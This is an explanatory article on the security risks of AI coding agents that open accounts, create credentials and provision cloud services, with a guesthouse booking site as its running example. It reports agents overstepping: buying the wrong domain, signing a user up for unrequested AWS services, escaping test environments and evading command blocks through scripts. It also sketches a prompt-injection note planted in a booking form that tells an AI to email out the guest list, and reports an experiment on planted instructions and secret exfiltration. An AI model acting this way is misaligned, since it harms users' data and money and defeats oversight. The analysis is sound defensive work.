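# AI agents that set up cloud services: the security and permission risks of letting them create and link accounts

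## What an agent receives when it sets up a service

A coding agent is a program built on a language model that writes code and runs commands and tools to complete a task. When a user asks for a website, the agent can write the pages, test them and fix what fails. But almost every web application also depends on services that other companies sell, such as a machine to run it on or a database. Until recently, a person set up these services and gave the agent whatever it needed. Agents now do much of the setup themselves, and by the end of a session they may hold accounts, secrets and the power to spend money, all in the user's name.

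How much of this a person sees depends on how the user runs the agent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (Jha, Anand and colleagues, 2026) sorts agents into six levels by what the human still approves. At level 3, the agent runs commands while a person supervises the session and approves the risky steps. At level 4, it plans, builds and submits on its own, and the person looks at the finished result, after any accounts have been opened. The same product can work at either level.

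### What deployment requires

Before an agent can put an application into production, it needs an account with a host, a way to pay and an API token, according to Cloudflare (2026), a company that hosts websites and registers domains. The token is a secret that lets software give the host instructions.

A person used to set up the account, payment details and access token by hand. They signed up with an email address, accepted the terms and entered a card number in a billing form. Then they created a token in the provider's dashboard and copied it into a file where their software could find it. The work was tedious, but it meant that a person saw each account, charge and secret before it existed and could decline it.

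On 30 April 2026 Cloudflare announced that agents could do all of this through Stripe Projects, a command-line tool from the payments company Stripe. The user signs in to Stripe and tells the agent what to build. The only other human steps are accepting Cloudflare's terms of service and, if Stripe has no payment method on file, providing one when the agent asks.

### The booking site and the basic terms

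Suppose the owner of a guesthouse asks an agent to build a booking site. The agent will use four companies to provide hosting and a domain, a database of rooms and guests, guest sign-in, and confirmation emails. The owner already takes card payments from guests through a payment account, and she asks the agent to link it to the site so that guests can pay deposits.

Each of the four companies is a provider. In its documentation as of autumn 2026, Stripe distinguishes between the provider account (the customer's account at the company), the service (a product the company offers), and the resource (one instance of that product, with its credentials and settings). The guest database is a resource, and a second database for testing would be another. Provisioning means creating and configuring any of these so software can use it.

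An orchestrator is a platform that vouches for the signed-in user to providers and sends them payment tokens and requests for credentials. A payment token is a limited reference to a payment method that lets a provider charge it without seeing the card number. Stripe is the orchestrator in Stripe Projects, but Cloudflare invites any platform with signed-in users to act as one, including companies that make coding agents. The company that supplies the agent could then also vouch for the user.

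An API, or application programming interface, is the set of requests that a provider accepts from other software. An API key is a secret string sent with those requests to identify the account to serve and bill. The booking site sends its key to the email provider every time it confirms a room. Such keys usually work as bearer tokens. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) defines a bearer token as one that anyone who has it can use in every way that any other holder can. The provider asks for no further proof of identity, so if a thief copies the key, the email provider cannot tell the thief's requests from the booking site's.

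OAuth is the standard that lets a user allow one application to act on an account held elsewhere without sharing the password. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) gives the example of a woman who wants a printing service to fetch her photos from a photo-sharing site. If she gave the printing service her password, it could do anything in her account until she changed the password. With OAuth, she signs in to a server trusted by the photo site and approves the request there. The server then issues the printing service an access token with its own limits and lifetime. The guesthouse owner could connect her payment account in the same way.

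Those limits are the token's scope, the actions and resources that a credential permits. In Cloudflare's *API token template URLs*, "read" permission lets software look at a setting, while "edit" also lets it create, change and delete. A token can carry either permission for one domain or for all of them. None of the permission types on that page lets an agent create things without also letting it delete them.

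A provider applies such rules through identity and access management (IAM). Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) stress in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that IAM has two separate jobs. Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization decides whether the rules allow it. An agent with a valid token may still lack the authority for a particular action. Cloudflare writes its rules as policies that allow or deny actions on named resources. A deny rule overrides an allow rule, and Cloudflare refuses any action that no policy mentions. The owner could write a policy that lets a token edit the guesthouse's domain and nothing else.

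Last, an MCP server is a service that offers tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. The database provider might run one with a tool that queries a table and another that creates a database. In the protocol's 28 July 2026 version, described in Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), a server can run on the user's machine or remotely. The host, the application in which the agent runs, is responsible for enforcing consent and handling the user's authorization decisions. A user can therefore check the host to find out whether she will be asked before a tool runs.

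### Using, creating and adding authority

People easily run three powers together here, because one agent can exercise all of them in the same terminal within a few minutes.

The smallest power an agent can receive is to use an existing service. For example, the site can send an email, or the agent can read a table. The credential's scope limits what can go wrong, and revoking the credential ends the access.

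When an agent creates a resource in an existing account, such as a test database or another domain, it can cost the user money and give existing credentials access to more. For example, a Cloudflare policy can cover all the domains in an account, so a token with that policy would also work on any domain the agent buys later, even if nobody changes the token. Still, the user knows about the account, and the new resource shows up on a bill she already receives.

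An agent that creates an account or a credential adds to the authority that exists. When an OAuth access token expires, an application can use a refresh token to get a new one, but only with what Hardt calls "identical or narrower scope". However often it does this, it never holds more authority than the user granted. A token that can create other tokens has no such limit. Cloudflare warns that one made from its template for this purpose can produce tokens with access to any of the user's resources. The company strongly recommends giving it no other permission, and suggests setting an expiry date and restricting its use to known network addresses. A person has to create the first such token in the dashboard.

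A credential can do far more than its listed permissions suggest. A token that can only create other tokens can be used to do almost anything, by creating a second token with the necessary permissions and then using that one. This also makes access harder to revoke. Unless the provider records which credential created which, an owner who revokes the original still has to find the credentials it created. A new account raises the same problem on a larger scale, since it comes with its own keys and bill, at a company the user may never have heard of.

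*DelegateGuard* (2026) lists the relevant questions for any agent that acts for a user: whether it may expand its own permissions, whether it may pass authority on, and whether its authority persists after revocation. All three answers should be no for an agent that merely uses a service, but they may be yes for an agent that can create credentials.

Stripe has one command that only connects or creates a provider account, and another that adds a service. The second command also connects or creates the account, if necessary, before it provisions the resource. A user who tells her agent to "add a database" may therefore have authorised a new account at a new company without noticing.

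### What exists when the agent finishes

The owner asked for a website. Assuming that she had no account with any of the four providers, she now has roughly the following.

| Part of the site | Account | Main credential | Charge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hosting and domain | New | API token that deploys the site | Monthly plan; yearly domain fee |
| Database | New | Database address with user name and password | Monthly plan or usage |
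| Sign-in | New | Secret key with which the site verifies guests | Free at first, perhaps, then a plan |
| Email | New | API key that sends mail in the guesthouse's name | Plan or price per message |
| Guests' payments | Existing, now linked | API key or OAuth token for taking deposits | Processor's fee on each deposit |

Several other items are easier to overlook. The orchestrator has issued a payment token to each provider that charges, and the agent's machine may still have a signed-in session with the orchestrator. The link between the orchestrator and each provider account also remains after the job is done. With Stripe, it stays authorized until the user explicitly removes it. Permission that outlasts the task it was given for is called standing access, and setting up the booking site creates a good deal of it.

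The rows of the table also depend on one another. The running site needs the database password, the sign-in key, the email key and the payment credential, and anyone who can deploy code to the host can read all four. The hosting token, which nominally covers only hosting, can therefore be used to reach the guests' records and their deposits.

If the owner already has an account with one of these providers, the agent works inside that account, which could contain her other sites. Avoiding a new account may therefore not be safer.

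### Where harm can come from

The booking site can go wrong without an attack, because the agent can misunderstand the request or do more than the owner wanted. Ordinary language leaves a lot open. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example "Handle my travel", which sets no spending limit and doesn't specify whether a non-refundable ticket is acceptable. Similarly, "Build me a booking site" leaves open which plan to buy, who may read the guest list, and whether the agent may delete a database that it takes for a leftover from testing. The agent will settle these points itself, and it can do anything its credentials permit. Jha and colleagues put unreliable agents and manipulated agents in a single class, but a user choosing safeguards has reason to distinguish them, since filtering hostile text doesn't help when an agent misreads an honest request. This kind of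 harm depends on how far the agent's permissions exceed the task, whether a person sees a consequential step before it happens, and whether anyone can undo it afterwards.

An outsider can also steer the agent through text it reads. The underlying weakness is older than language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* describes a compiler on a commercial time-sharing system that had permission to write in its own directory, where it kept usage statistics. Users could name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the billing file, which was in the same directory, and the compiler overwrote it, even though the user had no right to change that file. Hardy traces the fault to a program that draws authority from two sources and has no way to keep them apart. He adds that the code was correct when its programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody later gave the compiler permission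 to write in that directory. Similarly, following the instructions in a setup guide is harmless until the agent also has the keys to a guest database.

This is the confused deputy problem, in which a party that lacks a permission achieves its ends through a program that has it. Recent definitions differ on who that party is. In *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026), it is the user. For example, an employee who isn't allowed to open the salary database asks an agent with access to open it, and the agent does. This definition doesn't fit the guesthouse example, because the owner has every right to her own data. There, the party without permission is whoever wrote the text. *Delegation Without Trust* (Dantuluri and Sundi, 2026) uses the term in this second sense, for an agent with legitimate authority that injected content redirects to an attacker's goal.

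A guest could type a note into the "special requests" box telling any AI system that reads it to email the full guest list to a certain address. If the owner asks her agent weeks later to find out why some bookings failed, the agent reads the note along with everything else. It has the database password and the email key, so if it follows the note, both providers receive valid requests from an authorised customer and carry them out, and the attacker never needs a credential. Hardy's compiler received the file name in a separate field, but Jha and colleagues point out that a language model receives the user's instructions and the retrieved text as one sequence, with no enforced separation between them.

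This raises the questions of who can write what the agent reads, what the agent can do after reading it, and whether anything outside the model checks the action. Dantuluri and Sundi, who work for a company that sells such checks, propose that a system is sound only if an agent under an attacker's complete control still cannot exceed the authority that the user delegated. That is a sensible minimum, and it limits the damage. But an attacker could still steal the guest list if the owner gave the agent general permission to read bookings and send mail, because each step would be within the agent's authority. According to Jha and colleagues, making an agent's authority depend on where an instruction came from is an open problem.

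Someone who steals a bearer token can send requests from their own machine even while the agent is switched off, so a more careful model would not stop them. The risk depends on where each credential is stored, who can read it, how long it stays valid, what it gives access to, and whether the provider ties it to a particular machine so that a copy is useless elsewhere. Theft can begin with a confused deputy, for instance when a planted instruction gets the agent to print a key into a public log. Somebody then has to revoke the key, because correcting or stopping the agent does not prevent the thief from using it.

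## Opening and linking accounts in the user's name

Every credential in the booking-site example belongs to an account, and a provider wants to know who an account is for before opening it. Under the protocol that Stripe and Cloudflare designed for Stripe Projects, the orchestrator attests to the user's identity. At AWS, Amazon's cloud business, the user still does most of the signing up and then gives the agent access.

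### The catalogue and the email match

The agent first runs a command that lists the available services. Cloudflare admits that the list is "arguably overwhelming to humans", but an agent can search all of it and choose services that fit the user's request. It doesn't need to ask the user, who doesn't have to know which company offers what.

Suppose the agent picks Cloudflare for the guesthouse's domain. Stripe then confirms to Cloudflare who is signed in. If the owner's Stripe email address already has a Cloudflare account, she goes through an ordinary OAuth approval, which gives Stripe's command-line tool access to that account. If not, Cloudflare immediately creates an account and returns credentials to the tool, which stores them where the agent can use them.

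So an existing customer has to approve access to her account, while a newcomer gets an account automatically. This makes some sense, since an existing account may hold live sites and a new one is empty, but by the end of the session the new account may hold a paid domain and the guest list.

Matching on email can also miss an existing account. If the owner registered at Cloudflare years ago with her personal address but uses the guesthouse's address at Stripe, the two won't match. The agent then builds the new site in a second Cloudflare account, and she may not find out until she looks for the site in her old account.

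The protocol uses familiar parts, including OAuth, payment tokens and OpenID Connect, the standard behind many "sign in with Google" buttons, according to Cloudflare. Before the protocol existed, Cloudflare had started work on a similar link with PlanetScale, a database company. In that link, Cloudflare is the orchestrator, and its customers can create PlanetScale databases without leaving Cloudflare.

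The number of companies one login now reaches is less familiar. Banna reported 49 providers by June 2026, 16 of them new, in *Stripe Projects adds new agent integrations, more providers, and custom developer controls*. Stripe listed 66 in its documentation of 24 November 2026, and said the protocol standardizes provisioning, plan selection, upgrades and credential handover.

Cloudflare promised in April that it and Stripe would share "a more official specification soon". That specification should include a rule, missing from Cloudflare's announcement, about what an orchestrator must verify before it vouches for anyone.

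### The AWS sign-up

AWS introduced its own simplified sign-up in September 2026, at first for a limited number of new customers. According to AWS, the customer goes to its website and chooses an existing Google, GitHub, Apple or Amazon login. She then enters her name, types in a code that AWS emails her, sets a password and gives her contact details. AWS creates a "project", which holds one AWS account and the settings for sharing it.

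The agent gets involved only after that. AWS's *Connect an AI coding tool* has the user copy a block of text from her AWS settings and paste it into her agent. The text directs the agent to a script that connects it to the project. The access lasts 12 hours at a time, and the agent's machine can renew it for 90 days without any action from the user. After that, she has to approve it in a browser again.

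Opening and linking an account through an agent is quick. Help Net Security's *AWS’s new sign-up gives accounts spend caps, email invites, and agent-set permissions* describes how Micah Walter, a solutions architect at AWS, signed in with his Google account and had a project within seconds. He pasted the text into the agent, which logged him in moments later. He then asked for a small service that hands out sequential numbers, and it was running at a public address within a few minutes. Walter works for AWS and his task was tiny, so this is closer to a best case than a typical one.

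On this evidence, a person creates the AWS account and an agent then works in it. *Claude Code Creates AWS Accounts via MCP* (Ganglani, 2026) describes an agent that also signs the user up. It summarises "I Let Claude Code Create My AWS Account", a post of 24 November 2026 by Rohini Gaonkar, a developer advocate at AWS. According to Ganglani, the user gives Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a single prompt. The agent calls a sign-up tool on AWS's MCP server, AWS creates the project, and the agent receives temporary credentials. Ganglani counts one human approval in the whole process.

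That doesn't fit the September instructions, which include an email code and a password. AWS may have shortened the process by November, or the agent may start the sign-up and the user may still have to log in through a browser, a step an enthusiastic summary could easily omit. As of 25 November, AWS's *Getting started* guide for its agent tools still describes a new user signing in with an existing login. Ganglani's account is second-hand, so the "one prompt" claim deserves some caution until AWS documents it.

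Either way, somebody has to decide to use AWS. With the Stripe catalogue, the agent can make that decision too.

### What the user has agreed to

Consent means knowingly agreeing to a particular thing before it happens. Someone who asks an agent to set up a cloud service might be agreeing to the task, a provider, that provider's terms, or a contract.

A user who tells an agent "Build me a booking site" clearly consents to the task, meaning the outcome she asks for, but people read too much further consent into her request. Consent to a provider means accepting that a named company will host her site or hold her guests' details, and consent to its terms means accepting the rules it sets for customers. A contract is the legal result, under which she owes the fees and carries the obligations, possibly without having read a word of it.

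An agent with permission to buy a domain can still choose the wrong one. In Cloudflare's demonstration video, the prompt specified superseal.club, but the agent chose superseal.cc, according to a Hacker News commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Cloudflare and Stripe Let AI Agents Create Accounts, Buy Domains, and Deploy*. Patrick Hughes, a developer also quoted in the article, had warned about this kind of mistake and pointed out that purchases like domains "do not unwind".

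In *An AI Agent Signed Him Up for AWS Services*, Smith (2026) relays an account from Christian Posta, an executive at the software company Solo.io, who asked an agent to fix a problem on his machine. The agent fixed it but also signed him up for AWS services he had never requested, and he wasn't sure what else it had touched.

If that is what happened, Posta consented only to a repair. But this is one vendor executive's anecdote, and Smith tells it in an article about a Solo.io product that monitors agents on employees' laptops. Smith doesn't say which agent or services were involved, or whether the agent opened a new account or switched something on in an account Posta already had. The last detail matters because an agent can switch on a service with any suitable credential it finds on the machine, and a stricter sign-up process wouldn't prevent that.

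Consent to the provider is the easiest kind to skip, because the product is designed to bypass the sign-up page. Stripe's guide for agents names about thirty services and instructs, "Do NOT tell the user to sign up manually". The agent should check the catalogue and set the service up itself. This is a reasonable way to keep agents from falling back on manual sign-up, but it also removes the moment when the owner would have seen an unfamiliar company's name and perhaps closed the tab. An agent may still ask whether the owner accepts the provider, and a good agent would, but the instruction doesn't require it.

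Users can also add several providers at once. One Stripe command builds an application from a template and sets up every service the template needs. Another takes a link that someone else has shared and creates a new copy of each service that person's project uses. The link never expires, and whoever made it has in effect chosen the companies the next user will deal with.

Banna also describes other platforms using Stripe Projects under their own branding to create services on their developers' behalf. A developer on such a platform might never learn which company holds her data. InfoQ quotes a commenter who recalled problems with a similar arrangement, in which the hosting company Fly.io opened accounts for its customers at Sentry, an error-tracking service. According to the commenter, customers could reach those accounts only through Fly.io and could not transfer the projects in them.

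Cloudflare's and Stripe's approaches to accepting terms of service are hard to reconcile. Cloudflare wrote in April that humans "must accept" its terms. Stripe's tool has an `--accept-tos` flag that accepts a provider's terms without prompting and an `--auto-confirm` flag that answers confirmation prompts. Stripe offers both flags for unattended use and lists agents among the intended users.

An owner who has read the terms and tells her agent to use the flag has accepted them, and the flag merely spares her a prompt. But the tool cannot distinguish this case from one in which the agent added the flag just to get past the prompt. Unless Cloudflare rejects acceptances made this way, its "must" only describes what users ought to do.

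Stripe tells agents to halt in one case, when the tool opens a browser so that the user can sign in. The agent must then explain the situation and run nothing further until the user confirms. This protects the login, which is separate from agreeing to a provider's rules.

Once a card is on file and Cloudflare's terms are accepted, an agent can buy a domain, and no separate human check is required for the purchase. A walkthrough quoted by InfoQ therefore overstates the protection when it places the remaining human checks "at the points of legal and financial consequences", since buying a domain is a financial consequence.

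If an agent accepts a provider's terms, the user should assume that she is bound by them until there is a clear ruling in her favour. Under AWS's documentation for its own service, the user is responsible for any actions her coding tool takes on her behalf in her projects, and for the security and cost of whatever it creates. That is the provider's own position, and a court might disagree where an agent clicked through terms that its user never saw.

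Shared projects make it less clear what the account owner has agreed to. AWS lets people connect an agent to a project that someone else has shared with them. Suppose the guesthouse owner invites a freelancer into her project and he connects his agent, which then creates something expensive. The owner presumably has to pay, although she agreed only to give the freelancer access.

The best available remedy is for the user to sign in, link her provider accounts and add a payment method before starting the agent. Stripe recommends this to avoid browser pop-ups in the middle of a session, but it also lets her choose each company by name and read its terms without an agent waiting on her. The remedy is only partial, because links approved for a booking site, for example, carry over to new projects under the same Stripe account. The agent also isn't limited to the linked providers, since it can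 still use the ordinary command to add a service from a company that isn't linked.

### Relying on the orchestrator

A company that opens an account through its own form can run its own checks on the applicant. When Stripe vouches for the applicant instead, Cloudflare relies on checks that Stripe made earlier, perhaps years earlier and for another purpose. Stripe probably knows a fair amount about a business that takes card payments through it, but it may know much less about somebody who created a login last week to try Projects.

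AWS relies less on the outside login. Even after a customer signs in with Google, AWS verifies her email address itself and may place a temporary one-dollar hold on a card to confirm the account and prevent fraud.

The Stripe arrangement relies heavily on the email address. If an orchestrator vouched for an address it had never verified, a stranger could open accounts in the guesthouse owner's name. Her existing accounts would be safer, because she has to approve access to them through OAuth. Cloudflare asks companies that want to be orchestrators to email it, so it has a chance to reject careless ones. It matters how well Cloudflare screens them, because a provider that trusts ten orchestrators is exposed to the weakest checks among them.

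A stolen orchestrator login is worse than a stolen password at a single provider. With access to the owner's Stripe session, a thief could list her projects and copy one into an empty folder, with working credentials for its services. He could also upgrade plans within the spend limits and open accounts at companies she has never used. If she had already linked her existing Cloudflare account, he would not need the OAuth approval that protected it, because the link stays in force.

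An outsider may not need the login, because the agent's machine often has a live Stripe session. He can plant text that steers the agent into running the same commands. Stripe's attestation would still be accurate, since the owner is the signed-in user, but it wouldn't establish that she wanted the account.

Giving the agent its own identity would help with part of this. ITPro's *Trust and security top of mind* (2026) reports that at its 2026 re:Invent conference, AWS announced IAM for Agents, which assigns every agent and sub-agent a verifiable identity and credentials. A provider that knows which agent sent a request can block that agent without blocking the user. But the provider still can't tell whether the agent requested a new database because the user asked for one or because the agent followed an instruction in a guest's note.

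Defenders of the single login reasonably argue that it is safer than what it replaces. Without it, the owner would open four accounts herself, and she might well use the same password for all of them and then paste the keys into a chat window for the agent to use. One login that she protects properly, with a second factor such as a code on her phone, is easier to look after than four she has forgotten about. Ganglani, who is otherwise worried about the AWS flow, calls the removal of long-lived access keys "genuinely good security hygiene", because people leak such keys so often.

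The reply is strong for passwords, but for keys it depends on the product. AWS gives the agent temporary credentials, so a stolen copy soon expires. Stripe's tool saves the user from pasting keys, but it fetches each provider's own keys, which may stay valid for as long as the provider allows. The single login also makes every account depend on one point of failure. That is worthwhile only if the user protects the login better than they would have protected the separate accounts, and many people won't unless the orchestrator requires it.

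People with bad intentions can use the same convenience. One commenter in InfoQ's report wrote, sarcastically, that having to register domains by hand had really been holding back his ability to commit fraud. The problem is plausible, but his comment isn't evidence of how often it happens. Free credit is an obvious target, since AWS gives new accounts $100 of it. Attestation could make abuse easier or harder. One orchestrator login that passes the checks can open accounts at dozens of companies, but those accounts all trace back to the same login, which gives a provider more information than a throwaway email address. Whether that helps depends on providers and orchestrators telling each other about abuse, and on the orchestrator closing the login when they do.

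### Accounts outside a company's control

So far the user has been spending her own money on her own business. An employee can also have an agent open and link accounts, using his employer's data.

Larger companies usually group their AWS accounts into an Organization, where a central team can write policies that restrict every account. Ganglani says that an account created through the new sign-up starts outside the company's Organization. AWS's *Compare sign-up options* indirectly supports him. A user's projects form their own organization, and AWS manages its control policies. Customers who want to write their own policies have to use the older, "advanced" sign-up. An employee who uses the new sign-up therefore works under AWS's defaults, and the employer's policies don't apply to the account.

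This is not entirely new. Ganglani's comparison shows that an account from the older sign-up also stays outside the company's Organization until somebody invites it in. Employees with a credit card have always been able to open unofficial cloud accounts.

Opening an account now takes less effort and is less likely to be noticed. Most new AWS customers no longer need to enter a card, according to Help Net Security, so there may be no expense claim for the finance department to query. AWS says that if the user is already signed in to a Google account in his browser, the sign-up will use that account. Even on a work laptop, that could easily be his personal account. The company's data would then be in an AWS account that belongs to him, and he would still have access to it after leaving the company.

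Something similar can happen with Stripe Projects. Cloudflare matches accounts by email, so if an employee's work address has no account, Cloudflare opens a new one, even if the company has had an account for years under an administrator's address. Stripe also expects teammates to connect their "personal provider accounts" to a shared project. However, the tool writes a file named `state.json` that lists a project's services, and Stripe tells teams to commit it to their shared code. A security team can find many of these accounts by searching the company's repositories for that file, although the search will miss any project stored only on an employee's laptop.

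Companies seem to overestimate how much they know about what their employees use. Smith cites a March 2026 survey commissioned by the identity company Okta. Nine in ten executives felt sure they knew what AI tools their staff had running, yet 52% of employees said they had used some without approval. The survey is only weak evidence, because Okta sells products for this problem and the question was about tools, not cloud accounts.

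An account opened outside a company's AWS Organization can be brought into it later. Help Net Security reports that a project's owner can switch on AWS's advanced features at no extra cost and without taking anything offline, and that the account then becomes part of a configured AWS Organization. That Organization may not be the employer's, so the company still has to find the account and bring it under its own policies. Everything set up before the switch stays in place, including any access rules the agent wrote, and the new administrator has to check those rules without being able to ask the agent why it wrote them.

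## What a cloud sandbox isolates and what it does not

An agent needs a machine on which to run the commands that open and use cloud accounts. Many products now supply a cloud sandbox, an isolated remote machine where the agent runs code. The sandbox largely protects the files on the user's own laptop, but the agent can still do lasting damage to a database that another company runs for the user.

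### The machine and its files

A sandbox is usually a container or a virtual machine. A container is a set of programs that the operating system keeps apart from the rest of the computer. The programs have their own files and network connections but share the computer's kernel, the core of its operating system. A virtual machine runs its own kernel on simulated hardware, so hostile code inside it has fewer ways to reach the host, the real computer underneath.

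Each Claude Code cloud session starts on a new virtual machine with a fresh copy of the user's code repository, according to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments* as of July 2026. Anything the user has installed or configured only on their own computer is not carried over. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, creates a container for each cloud task, according to OpenAI's *Cloud environments* as of June 2026. Cloudflare sells sandboxes to developers who build their own agents. The developer requests a sandbox by name, and it sleeps when idle and wakes at the next request.

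If the guesthouse owner's agent deletes the wrong folder in a cloud sandbox, it deletes only a copy. Her photos and saved passwords were never on that machine, and she can abandon the session and start another.

However, a new session may reuse files from an earlier one. Anthropic saves the file system after the user's setup script runs and reuses it for about seven days. OpenAI keeps a container's state for up to 12 hours, and on its Business and Enterprise plans, everyone with access to the same configuration shares that state. A malicious package installed during setup can therefore reappear in the user's later sessions or in a colleague's.

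The isolation can also fail. In 2026, agents from more than one AI company got out of test environments and reached outside systems.

### Rules for outgoing traffic

A sandbox also needs rules for outgoing network traffic, and here the products differ a lot.

Codex runs a cloud task in two phases. Setup scripts run first with full internet access, and then the agent runs with internet access off by default. OpenAI removes stored secrets before the agent starts. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, as of May 2026, users can allow the agent to reach every site, a preset list of common development sites, or only the sites they name. They can also limit the agent to HTTP GET, HEAD and OPTIONS requests, which normally fetch information without changing anything.

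Claude Code had four levels of network access in July 2026: None, Trusted, Full and Custom. The default was Trusted, which let the agent reach software package registries, GitHub and the large cloud platforms. By December, Anthropic called the default Limited and described it in much the same way.

Cloudflare leaves more network control to the developer. As of May 2026, Cloudflare's *Handle outbound traffic* describes a small program outside the sandbox that handles each web request and can refuse it based on its destination or method. The developer can allow access to an address during setup and block it afterward. In a preview version of its documentation, Cloudflare tells developers to set `enableInternet = false` to block the public internet, so access is presumably open otherwise. If the developer supplies a list of allowed hosts, Cloudflare blocks all others.

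Default internet access varies by company. Cursor's *Secrets & Network* says that agents have it by default, and E2B's *Internet access* says the same of sandboxes. Vercel also leaves its sandboxes unrestricted unless the customer sets a policy, while GitHub puts its Copilot agent behind a firewall. A buyer told that an agent "runs in a sandbox" therefore still has to ask what it can connect to.

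The strict defaults also make it harder to set up services. Neither OpenAI's list of common sites in May nor Anthropic's default list in July included Stripe's address, so an agent in either sandbox can't use Stripe Projects to set up the booking site until the owner loosens the network rules. Anthropic's July list did allow every address ending in `amazonaws.com`, so a Claude Code session with AWS credentials could have worked on a live AWS account without any change to the network settings.

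### Requests that take effect elsewhere

The sandbox limits what the agent's code can do to the machine it runs on. If the owner has opened the network and the agent holds a valid credential for the guest database, the agent can delete that database without breaking out of the sandbox. The database is on the provider's computers, and the provider deletes it after checking the credential.

With Stripe Projects, this takes one command, `stripe projects remove`. In its July 2026 command reference, Stripe warns that the command deletes the resource in the provider's own system and that the user cannot undo it, so discarding the sandbox afterwards does not restore the guest list. Stripe also uses removing a service as its example of when to use the `--auto-confirm` flag.

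Even if a sandbox fully isolates the machine an agent runs on, the agent can still change a cloud provider's settings so that anyone on the internet can read a database.

An agent can also act through other machines. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (Goel, 2026) considers a sandboxed agent that can trigger a deployment pipeline, the automated process that tests new code and puts it into production. The pipeline runs outside the sandbox and often holds production credentials that the agent lacks. The agent can write a script and have the pipeline run it, so the agent's effective permissions include the pipeline's.

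Connectors also let an agent reach services outside the sandbox. In Claude Code, a connector is an MCP server that the user has attached to her session, such as one from her database provider. Its traffic passes through Anthropic's servers, so the sandbox's list of allowed addresses does not apply to it. A user who chooses a very strict network setting but attaches her database has still given the agent a way to change that database. Anthropic advises users to remove any connector they don't need.

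Codex has one control that depends on the action itself. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, as of May 2026, Codex always requires approval for a call to an outside tool if the tool's description marks the call as destructive. This is useful, but it relies on whoever wrote the tool to label destructive calls honestly and completely.

### Why an allowed address is still dangerous

The user should restrict outgoing traffic. A short list of permitted addresses stops an agent from sending the guest list to an unknown server or downloading code from one. If the network is off and no connectors are attached, as in a Codex task on default settings, the agent has no direct way to call a provider.

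But an agent that creates a database has to reach the database company, and the same address typically accepts requests to create, read and delete databases. A rule that allows or blocks addresses treats all these requests alike. The security vendor Formal argues in *Sandboxing agentic coding tools is a networking problem* that such rules are often too coarse to separate the actions a user wants from the ones they don't. Formal has an interest in selling finer controls, but the point holds for any provider that uses one address for everything.

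Filtering requests by HTTP method helps somewhat. An agent that can only fetch information will struggle to delete anything, but it also can't create the database or deploy the site. Many database services accept every query through the same method, POST, whether the query reads one booking or erases them all. A request that only fetches a page can still send data out in its URL.

Allowing an agent to reach a large provider creates a further risk because anyone can rent storage there. An agent with permission to reach any AWS address can send the guesthouse owner's data to an outsider's AWS account as well as to her own. According to Formal, attackers have already used overly broad lists of allowed domains to steal sensitive information.

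Anthropic applies a finer rule to GitHub. All GitHub traffic passes through a separate proxy, which lets a session push code only to its current working branch and limits GitHub API requests to the repositories attached to that session. This works because Anthropic knows what GitHub's requests mean. A developer on Cloudflare could write similar rules for other services, but someone would have to write them for each provider and update them as the providers change their products. It is usually more practical for the provider to enforce the limit through the credential.

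### Goel's experiment

Goel, who works at Microsoft, wrote his paper in May 2026 about agents that behave as their makers intended, on infrastructure that works as designed. He sorts the risks into six overlapping types:

- **Capability–intent mismatch:** the agent has tools that its task doesn't require.
- **Ambient authority leakage:** every command the agent runs inherits the credentials and network access of the machine.
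- **Indirect secret exposure:** a secret gets out through a side channel, such as the error log of a failed deployment.
- **State persistence:** a change to a file or setting affects later work, after the agent has finished.
- **Prompt injection:** text from an outsider overrides the user's instructions.
- **Composition:** several steps do harm together although each would be harmless alone.

Goel then tested four of these scenarios with a simple agent that used OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The agent could read and write files, run commands, make web requests and start a pipeline. He ran each scenario ten times without a safeguard and ten times with one designed for that scenario, for 80 runs in total. He counted a run as unsafe if the agent went beyond its task, for instance by reading a secret or sending data out.

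| Risk | Safeguard | Unsafe runs without it | Unsafe runs with it | Successful tasks, without and with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Using a command line when file tools would do | Short list of permitted tools | 4 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 and 6 |
| Following instructions planted in a repository | Filter on file contents | 9 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
| Reading secrets from the machine's environment | Removing the secrets | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |
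| Running pipeline scripts that send secrets out | Policy check on scripts | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 and 10 |

The safeguards also affected running time very differently. Removing secrets added about 23 seconds. The policy check saved about 208 seconds because the agent made fewer exploratory calls. The content filter added 3,219 seconds, nearly 54 minutes, because the agent kept trying to work around the text the filter had removed.

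These numbers are too small to show much. Zero unsafe runs out of ten is compatible with a true rate of roughly 25%, and the fall from nine to five could easily be chance. Goel used one model and synthetic tasks, and he presents the results as an illustration without claiming to show how common the risks are. He also wrote both the problems and the remedies, and an agent could not leak a secret that a remedy had already removed.

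The safeguards that took something away from the agent or blocked a specific action worked in every run, but the one that tried to recognise bad text failed half the time. This makes sense because, as Goel explains, instructions planted among relevant material are hard to tell from legitimate input.

Removing the secrets is the most effective remedy, but also the hardest to apply to the booking site. Goel could remove them because the agent could finish its task without them, but an agent that sets up a database needs some authority over databases. Goel leaves to future research the deployments in which legitimate work requires broader authority, which include every agent that sets up cloud services.

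### Terok and the limits of a better sandbox

A more complete sandbox can cover several of these risks at once. Vyskočil, Pöschel and Knüpfer (2026), in *Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment*, describe open-source software they built at a German research centre to let coding agents work without step-by-step supervision. They started with a container but soon found that it wasn't enough.

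The design treats the agent, the text it reads and the code it writes as untrusted. It distinguishes five areas: the user's computer, the container, the shared code repository, the language model provider, and the rest of the world.

The container keeps the agent away from the user's computer. A firewall blocks outgoing connections unless the user has approved the destination. A vault holds credentials outside the container and adds them to outgoing requests. A "git gateway" gives the agent its own copy of the code repository, and a person reviews the agent's changes before forwarding them to the original.

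Vyskočil and colleagues also explain why they rejected lighter measures. Most people who have to approve every command will eventually choose "allow all". Agents can also get around lists of forbidden commands. The researchers cite reports of agents that had no permission to use `git` but got the same result through a Python script.

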